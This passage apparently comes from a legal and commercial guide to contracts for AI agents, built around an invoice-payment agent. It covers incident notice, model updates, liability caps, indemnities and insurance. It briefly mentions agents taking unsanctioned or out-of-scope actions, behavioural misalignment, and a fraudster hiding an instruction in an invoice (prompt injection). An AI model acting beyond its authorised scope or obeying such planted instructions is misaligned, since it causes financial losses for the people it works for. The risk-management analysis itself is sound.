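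Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises parties to consider whether the definition covers behavioural misalignment, in which the agent acts against the user's intentions even though no one has attacked it. It also mentions events such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in the data an agent saves for later use.

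Suppliers can fairly object to a very broad definition of "security incident", because it could cover every mistyped amount. Mayer Brown itself says it is an open question whether some behaviour is an incident, a product defect or a limitation of the technology. The parties can avoid that argument by defining a separate "agent incident" by its effects. For the payment agent, it might mean any action the authority schedule forbids, any failure of the stop switch, or wrong payments of more than $10,000 in a day.

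The deadline for notice should reflect how quickly losses grow. Some contracts may borrow the 72 hours that EU data-protection law generally gives companies to report a personal data breach to the regulator. The table compares two faults, one that sends money to the wrong accounts at the hourly limit and one that overpays every invoice by 1%. It assumes that the account holds enough money and that 100 invoices of $4,000 arrive evenly over each day.

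| Time until the manufacturer hears | Payments to wrong accounts | Overpayments of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Up to $250,000 | About $170 |
| 24 hours | Up to $6 million | $4,000 |
| 72 hours | Up to $18 million | $12,000 |

For the first fault, even one hour is slow. The supplier should therefore have to pause the agent when it detects such a fault and notify the manufacturer afterwards. Notification deadlines also usually run from when the supplier becomes aware of the problem. AISI took three days to detect its agents' unsanctioned actions. After a similar delay, a supplier could meet a 24-hour deadline and still notify the manufacturer up to four days after the problem began.

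Suppliers resist short deadlines for reporting incidents because early facts are often wrong and a customer may treat the first message as an admission of fault. The contract can initially require only an automatic alert, followed within an hour by a phone call to say which payments are affected and whether the agent is still running, and can state that neither is an admission of fault. A written account could follow within a day. A financial firm may need it sooner to meet its own duties under DORA, the EU law that covers reporting of major technology incidents.

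### Investigation, repair and restart

After an incident, each side holds part of the evidence. The supplier has the agent's instructions and model records, while the manufacturer has its accounts and bank statements. Mayer Brown warns that companies may struggle to tell whether the cause was an attack, a configuration error, flawed training data or the model's own behaviour. The supplier should preserve the exact version of the agent that failed, including anything stored in its memory, before anyone tries to fix it.

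Rerunning the agent on the same invoice may not reproduce the error because, as ASD notes, an agent can act differently even when its instructions appear identical. If the error occurs once in 100 attempts, a single rerun has a 99% chance of missing it. The supplier would need about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The contract can set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, for a report on the cause, but the supplier may never find the cause. The manufacturer's right to keep the agent off should not depend on proving who was at fault.

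Morgan Lewis describes "retraining windows", in which a supplier must update or retrain its model within a set time. This term suits a supplier that trains its own models. The payment agent's supplier buys access to someone else's model, so it may only be able to rewrite the instructions, remove a tool or switch to another version. A deadline for returning the agent's error rate to an agreed level is more realistic than a deadline for retraining.

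Before the agent restarts, the supplier should rerun the authority schedule's test cases and add the case that caused the incident. The agent could then return to a trial without real payments, which Morgan Lewis calls shadow mode. ASD recommends expanding an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. The manufacturer might therefore limit the restarted agent to $1,000 a payment and $25,000 an hour for a week, then restore the full limits if all goes well.

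### Changing the model

A supplier can change an agent overnight without touching anything in the manufacturer's offices. Lander & Rogers recommends that contracts require prior written notice of updates, the customer's consent to certain changes, and a duty to undo any change the customer did not approve. Suppliers have reasons to resist each of these terms:

| Term | What the manufacturer gains | Why a supplier resists | Possible compromise |
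|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the version | The agent it tested is the one it uses | Supporting many old versions is expensive, and some have security flaws | Fix it for six months, except for security repairs |
| Advance notice | Time to prepare | Urgent repairs can't wait, and details may help attackers | 30 days for planned changes, same-day notice for urgent ones |
| Retesting | Evidence that the new version keeps to the limits | Each customer could delay a release for all the others | An agreed set of tests with a deadline |
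| Return to the earlier version | A quick way out of a bad update | The old version may be gone or unable to read new data | Keep the old version available for 60 days |

The fixed version should include the agent's instructions, tools and filters as well as the model, since OpenAI's experiments suggest that these strongly affect whether a model stays within its scope. Even with a fixed version, the agent supplier cannot promise to keep the model available for longer than the model provider does.

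A fixed version also becomes riskier with age, as attackers learn its weaknesses. Mayer Brown advises against locking an agent project into the technology available at signing, because the tools will keep changing. An exception for urgent security repairs is sensible, but it gives an untested version access to the bank account. The manufacturer can lower the agent's payment limits until the tests are complete.

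The supplier could shorten retesting by running the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past invoices and comparing their payment requests. If the requests differ on 40 invoices, a clerk can examine those in under three and a half hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 2,000. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the supplier should still run the difficult cases from the original tests.

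Mack asks which obligation applies to which version when a system changes continuously. A simple answer is to apply every warranty and performance target to whatever version is in use, and to record that version in the log. A small customer that can get only one of the terms in the table should probably ask for notice, because it could then lower the agent's limits itself or give the work back to its clerks for a few days.

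### Rights that nobody uses

Stoel Rives says strong contract terms are like a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it, unless there are staff to use them. It says most contracts are filed away until there is a dispute or someone wants to leave.

Evidence from ordinary supply contracts supports this. Legal Reader's *Agiloft Research Reveals Hidden Procurement Value Gap* reports a survey of 2,005 senior procurement leaders, in which 52% said their organisation had failed to collect a contractual remedy in the past year because nobody had tracked or triggered it in time. Yet 97% were confident that they captured the full value of what they had negotiated. Agiloft sells contract software, so it benefits from the finding. The survey was not about AI, and figures on how often customers use their audit rights over agents are hard to find.

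Some companies also lose track of their agents. In a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies, 25% of those whose firms had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). If a manufacturer doesn't know what its agent can access, it can't tell whether its switch will stop everything.

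Icertis, another seller of contract software, surveyed more than 1,000 in-house lawyers at US companies. Icertis' *Governing Agents in an Autonomous Era* (2026) gives their answers when asked whether their team would know within 24 hours if an agent acted without the right people involved:

- 39% were very confident that they could see their agents' actions in real time.
- 39% would probably catch the action, but only after it had happened.
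- 8% said an action could go unnoticed for days or weeks.

The "nearly half" in Icertis' press release, *Half of Legal Teams Are Poised to Close the Agentic AI Visibility*, adds the 8% to the 39% who would catch an unauthorised action afterwards. These lawyers were predicting what would happen, not reporting unauthorised actions they had found. Many also used AI mainly as an assistant, and a company's engineers may see things that its lawyers don't. "Afterwards" could mean a minute later, which is soon enough to stop a queued payment but too late to stop an instant transfer.

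Only 38% of the lawyers surveyed regarded contracts as a way to govern AI agents, and another 32% saw the potential. Icertis argues that companies should close this gap, and LawNext's *Survey Legal Teams Lack Visibility into AI Agents' Actions, Icertis Research Finds* (2026) notes that Icertis could sell them the solution. Lawyers may also have good reason to doubt that a contract can govern an agent that nobody is monitoring.

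Response times are a more practical concern. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 32% of the organisations surveyed could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. In about 4%, a customer or outside partner noticed the problem first. Cequence sells security products for agents, so these figures also need some caution. If they are roughly right, many companies with a right to stop an agent immediately would take hours to do so.

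The manufacturer can prevent some of this by assigning each task to a named person and setting a date for it. Reviewing alerts and logs for half an hour a day takes ten hours a month. Checking 200 invoices takes about 17 hours, and testing the switch adds less than an hour a month on average. The total is about 28 hours, or a sixth of the 167 hours that clerks would need to process all 2,000 invoices by hand. Those hours belong in the cost of the agent when the manufacturer decides whether to buy it.

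## Dividing losses between the parties and insuring them

Even a manufacturer that spends 28 hours a month overseeing its payment agent will sometimes lose money to it. Standard terms usually leave such losses with the customer, but a customer with some bargaining power can shift part of them to the agent supplier, and an insurer may cover some of the rest.

### What standard terms do

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the published terms of nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two researchers separately read 14 documents and sorted the clauses into four categories: ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

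All nine providers give users the rights to what the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. The providers differ more over who pays when somebody else sues. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform, while JetBrains asks them to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

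Treude argues that this arrangement suited tools whose suggestions a programmer accepted or rejected one at a time. It suits agents less well because the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user was involved.

The findings are preliminary. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's consumer terms, Google's general terms of service and a 2023 service-level agreement for an Amazon coding tool, are a poor guide to business contracts. Published terms also don't show what large customers negotiate in private.

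However, the major providers' business terms also place responsibility on customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers who use its agent features decide what access and authority to give an agent and are responsible for its actions. They must also provide oversight appropriate to the possible consequences. A clause on payments makes them responsible for transactions made on their behalf and requires them to promptly report errors to the bank or payment company.

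Google's terms for the business edition of Gemini Enterprise make customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything the agents do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds customers and their users responsible for actions and failures to act based on their use of its AI services. In May 2026 AWS added terms for a service that lets developers build agents that make payments. Those terms make developers solely responsible for monitoring transactions, according to a summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms.

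In the payment example, it is the agent supplier that signs the model provider's terms, and it has a reason to pass the same responsibilities on to the manufacturer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement show what such a supplier might get in return:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None for the service or its outputs | The service will work materially as its documentation describes |
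| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Indirect loss | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as breach of confidentiality |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Gross negligence | No exception to the cap | The cap does not apply |

OpenAI has since replaced that agreement. ConductAtlas shows that the version dated 1 January 2026 still excludes indirect loss, and the site's automated summary gives the same 12-month cap.

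Trial features come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and offer no indemnity. The manufacturer should therefore ask whether its payment agent relies on any feature that the model provider labels "beta" or "preview".

Lawyers describe similar gaps in the contracts between suppliers and their business customers. A Mondaq article on UK law reports that many AI projects use standard software contracts with a few terms about agents added. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns of a growing "liability gap" as a result. Law firms earn money from rewriting contracts, but the providers' own terms support their description.

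### Promises of care and promises of results

A supplier can promise to do its work carefully, or it can promise a particular result. Whether the customer has a claim at all often depends on which promise the supplier made.

In the UK, a 1982 statute adds an implied promise of reasonable care and skill to contracts for services. Suppliers often exclude that promise and instead promise to follow "good industry practice". The Mondaq article suggests that for agents this might include testing before launch, starting with tightly restricted tasks, recording incidents and telling users about known limitations. A supplier that did all of this would probably have kept its promise even if the agent then sent $4,000 to a stranger.

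A careless supplier may also escape liability, because the manufacturer would have to prove that the carelessness caused that particular payment. This is difficult when an agent may not behave the same way twice. If the supplier had instead promised that payments would go only to accounts on the approved list, the bank statement would be enough to show a breach.

Suppliers usually refuse to guarantee an agent's accuracy because AI models make mistakes. That is reasonable when the agent has to decide whether a blurred figure on an invoice is $1,800 or $7,800, but less reasonable for the $10,000 payment limit, which ordinary software outside the model can enforce exactly. The manufacturer could therefore ask for an absolute warranty on the limits in the authority schedule and accept a percentage target for everything else. The supplier could fairly exclude errors caused by the manufacturer's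 records, such as a wrong account number in the approved list.

Broad exclusions may be weaker than they look. According to the Mondaq article, terms requiring human oversight are still effective where an agent regularly hands work back to people, but may not be where it runs without such checkpoints, because UK courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that makes the supplier's main obligation meaningless. A manufacturer can't count on winning that argument, but it can use the uncertainty to negotiate clearer terms.

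The article also recommends a trial with agreed criteria for success, a short minimum commitment and a right to end the contract without giving a reason. These terms make it cheaper to stop using an agent that keeps failing, but they don't recover money it has already lost.

### What a cap leaves uncovered

A typical software contract caps the supplier's liability at about one year's fees, according to the Mondaq article. For the payment agent, that is $120,000. Suppose the agent starts sending $10,000 payments to the wrong accounts, and none of the money comes back. If the hourly limit works, it stops the agent at a loss of $250,000. If the limit fails and people need 20 minutes to stop the agent, the loss is $6 million.

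| Liability cap | Supplier pays on a $250,000 loss | Supplier pays on a $6 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, $120,000 | $120,000 (48%) | $120,000 (2%) |
| Five years' fees, $600,000 | $250,000 (100%) | $600,000 (10%) |

Covering the larger loss of $6 million in full would require a cap of 50 years' fees, which few suppliers would accept. If the cap were raised from one year's fees to five, the manufacturer would recover another $480,000 of that loss. An hourly limit that worked would have prevented $5.75 million of it.

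The wording of a cap can matter as much as the multiple. Anthropic's and OpenAI's caps count fees paid in the previous 12 months, so they are lowest for new customers. If the manufacturer pays its own supplier $10,000 a month under a similar clause and the fault occurs after two payments, the cap is only $20,000. That would cover 8% of the smaller loss, at a time when the agent is new and mistakes are probably more likely. A fixed dollar cap avoids this problem.

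The contract should also specify whether the cap applies to each incident or to all incidents in a year. If three losses of $250,000 occurred in one year, the manufacturer would bear $150,000 of the $750,000 total under an annual cap of $600,000, but nothing if the same cap applied to each incident.

Suppliers may more readily accept a higher cap for a few named harms than for all claims. The payment agent's supplier might accept a $600,000 cap for payments that break the authority schedule and keep a $120,000 cap for all other claims. If the chance of a $250,000 loss from such payments is 1% a year, the higher cap adds $1,300 a year to the supplier's expected payout (1% of the $130,000 above the lower cap), or about 1% of its fee. The supplier's bigger worry is that one fault could bring claims from all its customers at once.

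### Losses that don't count

Most contracts also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" loss, which roughly means the knock-on effects of a breach. Courts differ on which losses count, so many contracts list the ones they exclude. Anthropic's list includes lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying substitute services.

Such a list can cost the customer more than a low cap does. Suppose the agent sends $250,000 to the wrong accounts and the manufacturer recovers half. The manufacturer also spends $8,000 on temporary clerks to do the agent's work. An unpaid vendor stops delivering parts, and the manufacturer loses $300,000 in profit while a production line stands idle. The total loss is $433,000.

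If the agent supplier's contract excluded the same losses as Anthropic's list, the manufacturer couldn't recover its lost profit. It might not recover the cost of the temporary clerks either, since they could count as a substitute service. If both were excluded, it could claim only the missing $125,000. It would recover $120,000 of that under a one-year cap and all of it under a five-year cap. With the five-year cap and no exclusion, it could recover the full $433,000. The manufacturer would therefore gain only $5,000 by negotiating the higher cap, and another $308,000 by also removing the exclusion.

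Few suppliers would agree to pay for a manufacturer's lost profits, because they can't know how much an idle production line costs. A compromise is to list the losses that count as direct: payments the manufacturer can't recover, bank charges, interest owed to vendors who were paid late, and the cost of paying invoices by hand while the agent is off. The supplier can estimate all of these before it signs.

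### Indemnities and gross negligence

The indemnities that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers cover intellectual property claims, so they would not help the agent supplier if the small firm with the frozen account sued it.

Customers also give indemnities to their providers, and these can be broader. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to applications the customers built, and exempted indemnities from the liability cap. A supplier that built its payment agent under those terms could owe OpenAI an unlimited amount if the small firm sued OpenAI. If a defect in the model had caused the error, the supplier's claim against OpenAI would normally be capped at a year's fees.

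The manufacturer could ask the agent supplier to indemnify it against outsiders' claims over payments that broke the authority schedule. The contract should also state who runs the defence. Under Anthropic's terms, the side that pays runs the defence, but it doesn't have to pay if late notice seriously damages that defence. The manufacturer would therefore need to forward a letter from the small firm's lawyer promptly. It might also want a say in any settlement with a vendor it hopes to keep.

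A customer whose losses exceed the cap may argue that the supplier was grossly negligent and that the cap therefore doesn't apply. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so the bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000.

The customer's argument is easier if the contract makes an exception for gross negligence, as OpenAI's 2025 agreement did, but the customer still has to prove it happened. Definitions vary, but gross negligence generally means a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and a single software bug may not qualify. The customer would have a much stronger case with evidence that the supplier had seen the same loop at another customer and ignored it.

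The parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by listing conduct that removes the cap. For the payment agent, the list might include releasing an untested version and switching off a payment limit without the manufacturer's consent. These are easier to prove than a general failure to take care, and a competent supplier can avoid both.

### Who could best have prevented the loss

Suppliers have a good argument against paying for every loss an agent causes. The customer decides which systems the agent can reach, keeps the list of approved vendors and chooses who monitors the alerts. The supplier can't see or control most of this. It may also charge two customers the same $120,000 fee even though one uses the agent to pay out ten times as much money as the other.

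The manufacturer has an equally good argument against paying. It can't inspect the model, it didn't test the latest update, and it may never hear that the agent failed at another company. A rule that always made the same side pay would therefore charge some losses to a company that couldn't have prevented them.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Their paper is mainly about whether online platforms may refuse agents that act inside a user's account. They say their economic model does not yield a unique liability rule, so the principle is a recommendation. Similar ideas have a long history in law and economics.

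In the earlier example, a runaway payment agent had a 1% chance each year of losing $1.2 million after recoveries, an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Suppose the supplier could prevent this with a software check that costs $5,000 a year, while the manufacturer could prevent it only by paying a clerk $40,000. Only the software check costs less than the expected loss, so only it is worth buying. But if the manufacturer bears the loss, it will sensibly decide not to hire the clerk, and the supplier will have little financial reason to add the check.

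A low cap weakens the supplier's incentive in a similar way. With a cap of $120,000, the supplier's expected liability is 1% of that, or $1,200 a year, which is less than the check costs. Raising the cap to $600,000 increases the expected liability to $6,000, which is enough to justify the check. Even with the low cap, the supplier may add the check to protect its reputation. The manufacturer could also offer to pay for the check, but only if it knows that such a check exists.

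If the manufacturer's finance manager tells the agent to pay all of one vendor's open invoices and forgets that two are in dispute, the manufacturer should bear the loss, because nobody else knew about the dispute. The answer changes if a fraudster hid the instruction in an invoice. Mayer Brown expects disputes over whether the developer should have blocked such an attack. The agent supplier is usually better placed to block it, since the supplier builds the software that decides which payments may go through. But if a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change a vendor's bank details, the manufacturer should bear the loss, because the agent paid the account the manufacturer had approved.

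If a new version of the model starts swapping digits in account numbers, the agent supplier, rather than the manufacturer, should pay for the loss. The manufacturer couldn't have known about the defect, while the supplier chose the model and could have tested the new version before using it. The supplier may not be able to recover the money from the model provider, whose standard terms are much less generous.

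The manufacturer can still stop the loss from growing. Suppose the contract gives it 30 minutes to respond to an alert. The agent sends $250,000, its hourly limit, to the wrong accounts in the first minute and triggers an alert, but nobody stops it for two and a half hours. It reaches the limit again in the second and third hours, bringing the total to $750,000. The supplier could bear the first $250,000 and the manufacturer the other $500,000. That division would be unfair if the supplier had also promised to pause the agent and failed to.

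**A wrong permission.** The manufacturer's IT department lets the agent edit vendors' bank details, although the authority schedule forbids it. The agent then changes a vendor's details and pays the wrong account. Zhang and Xu would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside its authorised scope, and the account owner responsible for conduct such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. A careless permission doesn't clearly fall under either rule. Under OpenAI's terms for its own agent features, the customer would bear the loss because the customer decides what access to give the agent.

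A better rule for the payment agent is that whoever set a permission pays for the losses the agent causes by using it. If the supplier instructed the manufacturer in its installation guide to grant full administrator access, the supplier should pay. Both sides can sign a list of the agent's permissions on the day it goes live, and the software can record every later change.

| Cause of the loss | Who should normally bear it | When the other side should |
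|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The manufacturer | The supplier's software failed to enforce a limit that would have blocked the payment |
| Model defect | The agent supplier | The manufacturer ignored an alert and the loss grew |
| Wrong permission | Whoever set it | The other side had promised to check permissions before launch |

Many losses have more than one cause. The model might swap two digits in an account number, the supplier's software might fail to flag an account that isn't on the approved list, and a clerk might approve the payment without checking it. The parties could divide such a loss in proportion to fault, but working out the proportions takes time and expert evidence. For a $4,000 payment, the investigation could easily cost more than the loss.

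A simpler rule works better for small errors. The supplier could refund any wrong payment of $5,000 or less, up to a total of $50,000 a year, without an inquiry into fault, and the parties could investigate only larger losses. Zhang and Xu mention escrow, in which a neutral third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. If the supplier placed the $50,000 in escrow at the start of each year, the manufacturer wouldn't have to chase it for refunds.

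### Which insurance may pay

Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contract leaves with either party. A company may already have several policies that seem relevant, but insurers wrote most of them with human mistakes, theft or hacking in mind. Coverage depends more on a policy's exact wording than on its name.

| Policy | What it typically covers | Difficulty with a payment agent's error |
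|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks, data breaches and sometimes system failures | There may be no attacker, and the system may have been working |
| Crime | Theft, and some frauds that trick employees into paying | The agent isn't an employee, and an honest error isn't a crime |
| Professional or technology liability | Customers' claims that a supplier's work was faulty | It protects the supplier, and may exclude promises that go beyond the general law |
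| General liability | Injury and damage to property | A misdirected payment is usually a purely financial loss |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that managers failed in their duties | It doesn't replace the missing money |

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent pays $9,000 into the fraudster's account. The manufacturer's crime policy might cover fraud only if it deceives an employee, and no employee saw the invoice. Its cyber policy might require unauthorised access to a computer system, but the invoice arrived by email at an address meant for invoices. The manufacturer could therefore have both policies and collect nothing. The manufacturer should ask its insurers about this example before the agent goes live and get their answers in writing.

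The supplier's professional liability policy also matters to the manufacturer, because it may fund any compensation the supplier pays. Many such policies exclude liability that exists only because the supplier made an unusually generous promise. That exclusion might apply to an absolute warranty on payment limits. If it does, the warranty still strengthens the manufacturer's claim against the supplier, but the manufacturer can't count on an insurer to pay it.

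The manufacturer can require the supplier to hold a stated amount of insurance and provide proof of it every year. The manufacturer should read the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate, since a certificate usually shows only the type of policy, the dates and the limits.

### AI exclusions and policies written for agents

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses an agent causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some have started to remove it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. An agent built on a language model would probably count as generative AI, because the model produces text.

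These clauses would make little difference to the payment agent, whose errors mostly cause financial loss. They matter more to a company whose agent schedules repairs to factory machines, because a missed repair could injure someone.

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. It is meant for policies that cover directors' liability, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. A supplier of AI agents with that clause in its professional liability policy might have no cover for the product it sells. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions, so the filings alone are not evidence that customers have lost cover.

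Other insurers have started to sell the cover that these clauses remove. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It covers claims against a company whose AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first so that the insurer can compare its later performance with the original result. If an agent processed 95% of invoices correctly in the assessment and 85% a year later, the drop could support a claim, but a rate of 85% from the start might not.

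The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society, and requires independent audits and repeated testing. Zhang and Xu similarly suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before receiving certification. An insurer that tests agents could do some of the checking that a small manufacturer can't afford. But it also needs to sell policies, and a demanding test may drive customers away.

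Insurers rarely publish prices for this cover, but the payment example shows what would determine them. Suppose the manufacturer wants to insure the $5.4 million that a five-year cap leaves uncovered after a $6 million loss. If the chance of that loss is 1% a year, an insurer should expect to pay $54,000 a year on average. It would have to charge more to cover its costs, so the premium could approach half of what the manufacturer pays for the agent each year.

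A loss that large requires both a runaway agent and a failed hourly limit. If the limit fails in only one runaway out of 100, the yearly chance of such a loss drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the expected claim drops to $540. An insurer would therefore have good reason to ask for tests of the limit and to refuse cover if the agent can change it. The manufacturer can use the same test results in negotiations with the insurer and the supplier.

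### When many customers claim at once

Insurers are more worried about one fault that causes losses at many companies than about one very large loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company using agents, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Aon arranges insurance and does not usually carry the risk itself, but it knows what insurers are willing to cover.

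Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $600,000, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $6 million. If it charges $9,000 per policy, it collects $9 million, enough to pay 15 claims. If the losses are independent, that covers all claims in about 95% of years.

If one shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $600 million in the other 1%. It would need almost 67 years of premiums to cover one such payout, which could come in the first year.

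Selling more policies doesn't spread an insurer's risk if the new customers use the same model. The insurer can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but reinsurers face the same problem if they cover many companies exposed to that model. The insurer could also limit how many customers it covers on each model, if it knows which model each agent uses and learns when a supplier switches models.

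Insurers can protect themselves more simply by capping the total they will pay for one event or by excluding widespread events. Some cyber policies already restrict cover for attacks or failures that affect many companies. A manufacturer with such a policy could recover $250,000 if only its own agent failed, but much less, or nothing, if a faulty model update caused the same loss at thousands of companies.

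The manufacturer should therefore ask its insurer how the policy treats a fault in a shared model, and ask the agent supplier the same question about its professional liability policy. The supplier's policy limit may apply to all its customers' claims in a year combined. In that case, $5 million of cover would pay in full only eight claims at the $600,000 liability cap.

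## Managing suppliers and dependence on a few model providers

When a faulty model causes losses for many customers at once and the agent supplier's insurance runs out, the supplier can still claim against the model provider, but it may not recover much. Suppose the supplier has 200 customers paying $120,000 a year each and spends $3 million a year on access to the model. Suppose also that a defect in the model costs every customer $250,000. If the supplier's contracts let customers recover that in full, it owes them $50 million, about twice its yearly revenue of $24 million. Under standard terms that cap the model provider's liability at a year's fees, the supplier would recover at most $3 million, or $15,000 per customer.

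### Who answers for a model the supplier doesn't own

Agent suppliers often tell customers that they can't make promises about another company's model. A Mondaq article on negotiating with these suppliers gives their reasons. They buy access on the model provider's standard terms and can't realistically negotiate them. They often get no earlier notice than anyone else that a model will change or be withdrawn. They didn't help build the model, can't see its training data and can't test every answer it might give. If the payment agent's supplier promises that the model will read every invoice correctly, it takes on a risk that it can't pass back to the model provider.

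The manufacturer can reply that the supplier chose the model, manages the agreement with the model provider and charges a single price for the whole service. Under traditional outsourcing contracts, a supplier is responsible for the subcontractors it selects, and the model provider is one of them. The manufacturer has no contract with the model provider, so if the supplier disclaims all responsibility for the model, the manufacturer may have nobody to claim against.

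The manufacturer has the better argument about who should be responsible for the model, but the supplier has a point about how much it can promise, because a promise to pay $50 million is worth little from a company that earns $24 million a year.

The manufacturer's case is weaker if it chose the model itself. Mayer Brown expects firms that assemble agents for customers to seek relief from liability when a customer insists on a particular AI provider against their advice. These firms may also favour a provider with which they have a business alliance, so the manufacturer should ask about such ties before it accepts a recommendation.

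Suppliers and customers had a similar dispute when suppliers moved their software to cloud platforms run by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Some suppliers compared a cloud outage to a power cut. They wanted to exclude cloud downtime from their availability targets, treat it as an event beyond their control, or limit compensation to what they recovered from the cloud provider. Customers objected that the supplier had chosen the platform and built its product around it.

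According to the Mondaq article, customers and suppliers eventually agreed to share responsibility, and contracts stayed focused on the service the customer had bought. Suppliers managed their exposure with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. The adjustment took years, and early customers often moved only the work that suited the protections then available.

The cloud compromise doesn't fit agents perfectly. A cloud failure usually makes a service unavailable, and a second data centre can take over. When a provider retunes a model, the payment agent stays available but may start to treat credit notes as invoices, and a second copy of the model would make the same mistake.

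A workable compromise for agents starts from the earlier split between guaranteed payment limits and percentage targets for everything else. The supplier also controls the agent's access to systems, the protection of the manufacturer's data and the logs, so it can guarantee those too. It can't guarantee the model's judgement, but it can promise that the agent will follow an agreed workflow. If a new model misses the targets, the contract could let the manufacturer leave with a refund and help moving the work. The manufacturer would still bear some risk, which the contract should state openly.

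For an important deployment, the manufacturer could also ask the model provider for direct rights, such as audit access or limits on how the provider uses the manufacturer's data. These rights would supplement the supplier's duties. A customer paying $120,000 a year is unlikely to get these rights.

### What each company can truthfully promise

Suppliers need knowledge to make honest promises, and Reed and colleagues find that this knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. Agent suppliers adapt models to the work in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the companies that trained the models. A chain may also include several suppliers, each adding software without fully knowing what the others have done.

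| Company | What it knows best | What it may not know | What it can truthfully promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's test results and known weaknesses | Which systems each agent can reach | To report known weaknesses and planned retirements |
| Agent supplier | The agent's instructions, tools and payment checks | How the model learned, and errors in the manufacturer's records | To enforce the limits and test each new model |
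| Manufacturer | Its vendors and the effect of a late payment | Failures at the supplier's other customers | To keep the vendor list correct and respond to alerts |

None of the three can truthfully promise that the agent will never pay the wrong account. Even if they shared everything they knew, some faults would appear only when their systems worked together. For example, a scanning tool might remove zeros from the start of every number because they don't change an amount. The supplier might have instructed the model to repair scanning errors, so it guesses the missing digits of an account number. The bank then accepts the payment because the guessed number matches a real account. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they send the money to the wrong account. The agent supplier can't rule out every such combination, but it can promise to test the whole chain with the manufacturer's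 invoices before launch.

In theory, the manufacturer could require the supplier to pass on what it knows, and the supplier could require the same of the model provider. Reed and colleagues doubt that this works well, because even without commercial secrecy the manufacturer would have to know what to ask for. For example, it probably wouldn't think to ask whether the model confuses account numbers until it had lost money that way.

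Disclosure can also be used against the company that makes it. Reed and colleagues point out that better monitoring produces better evidence of fault, which gives companies regulated by law a reason to prefer not to know. A supplier has a similar reason not to tell a customer about a weakness. The contract could offset this by reducing the supplier's liability for weaknesses it disclosed before signing and increasing it for those it knew about and hid.

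### Terms that address dependence

Most of the terms that make a manufacturer less dependent on its suppliers do little for the rest of its sector.

| Term | Main cost | Risk to the manufacturer | Risk to the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of models and subcontractors | Time to keep the list current | Lower, if it acts on the list | Lower only if somebody combines many companies' lists |
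| Flow-down terms | Negotiation or a higher price | Lower, because fewer duties stop at the supplier | Lower if a model provider improves its terms for everyone |
| Control over sub-agents | A slower, less capable agent | Lower | Lower, because faults have fewer routes to spread |
| A tested second model | Repeated tests and spare capacity | Much lower if the first model fails | Lower if companies choose different backups |
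| Data export | Storage and a yearly test | Lower, because leaving is easier | Little change |
| Help on exit | The supplier's hourly fees | Lower during a move | Little change, since a supplier can't help everyone at once |
| Continued service | Fees during the move | Lower while the model is available | Little change |

A disclosure term should cover each model and version, the cloud platforms and any subcontractor that handles the manufacturer's data. It should also cover models the agent uses only occasionally. When filters block a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent sold as running on one model may run on two.

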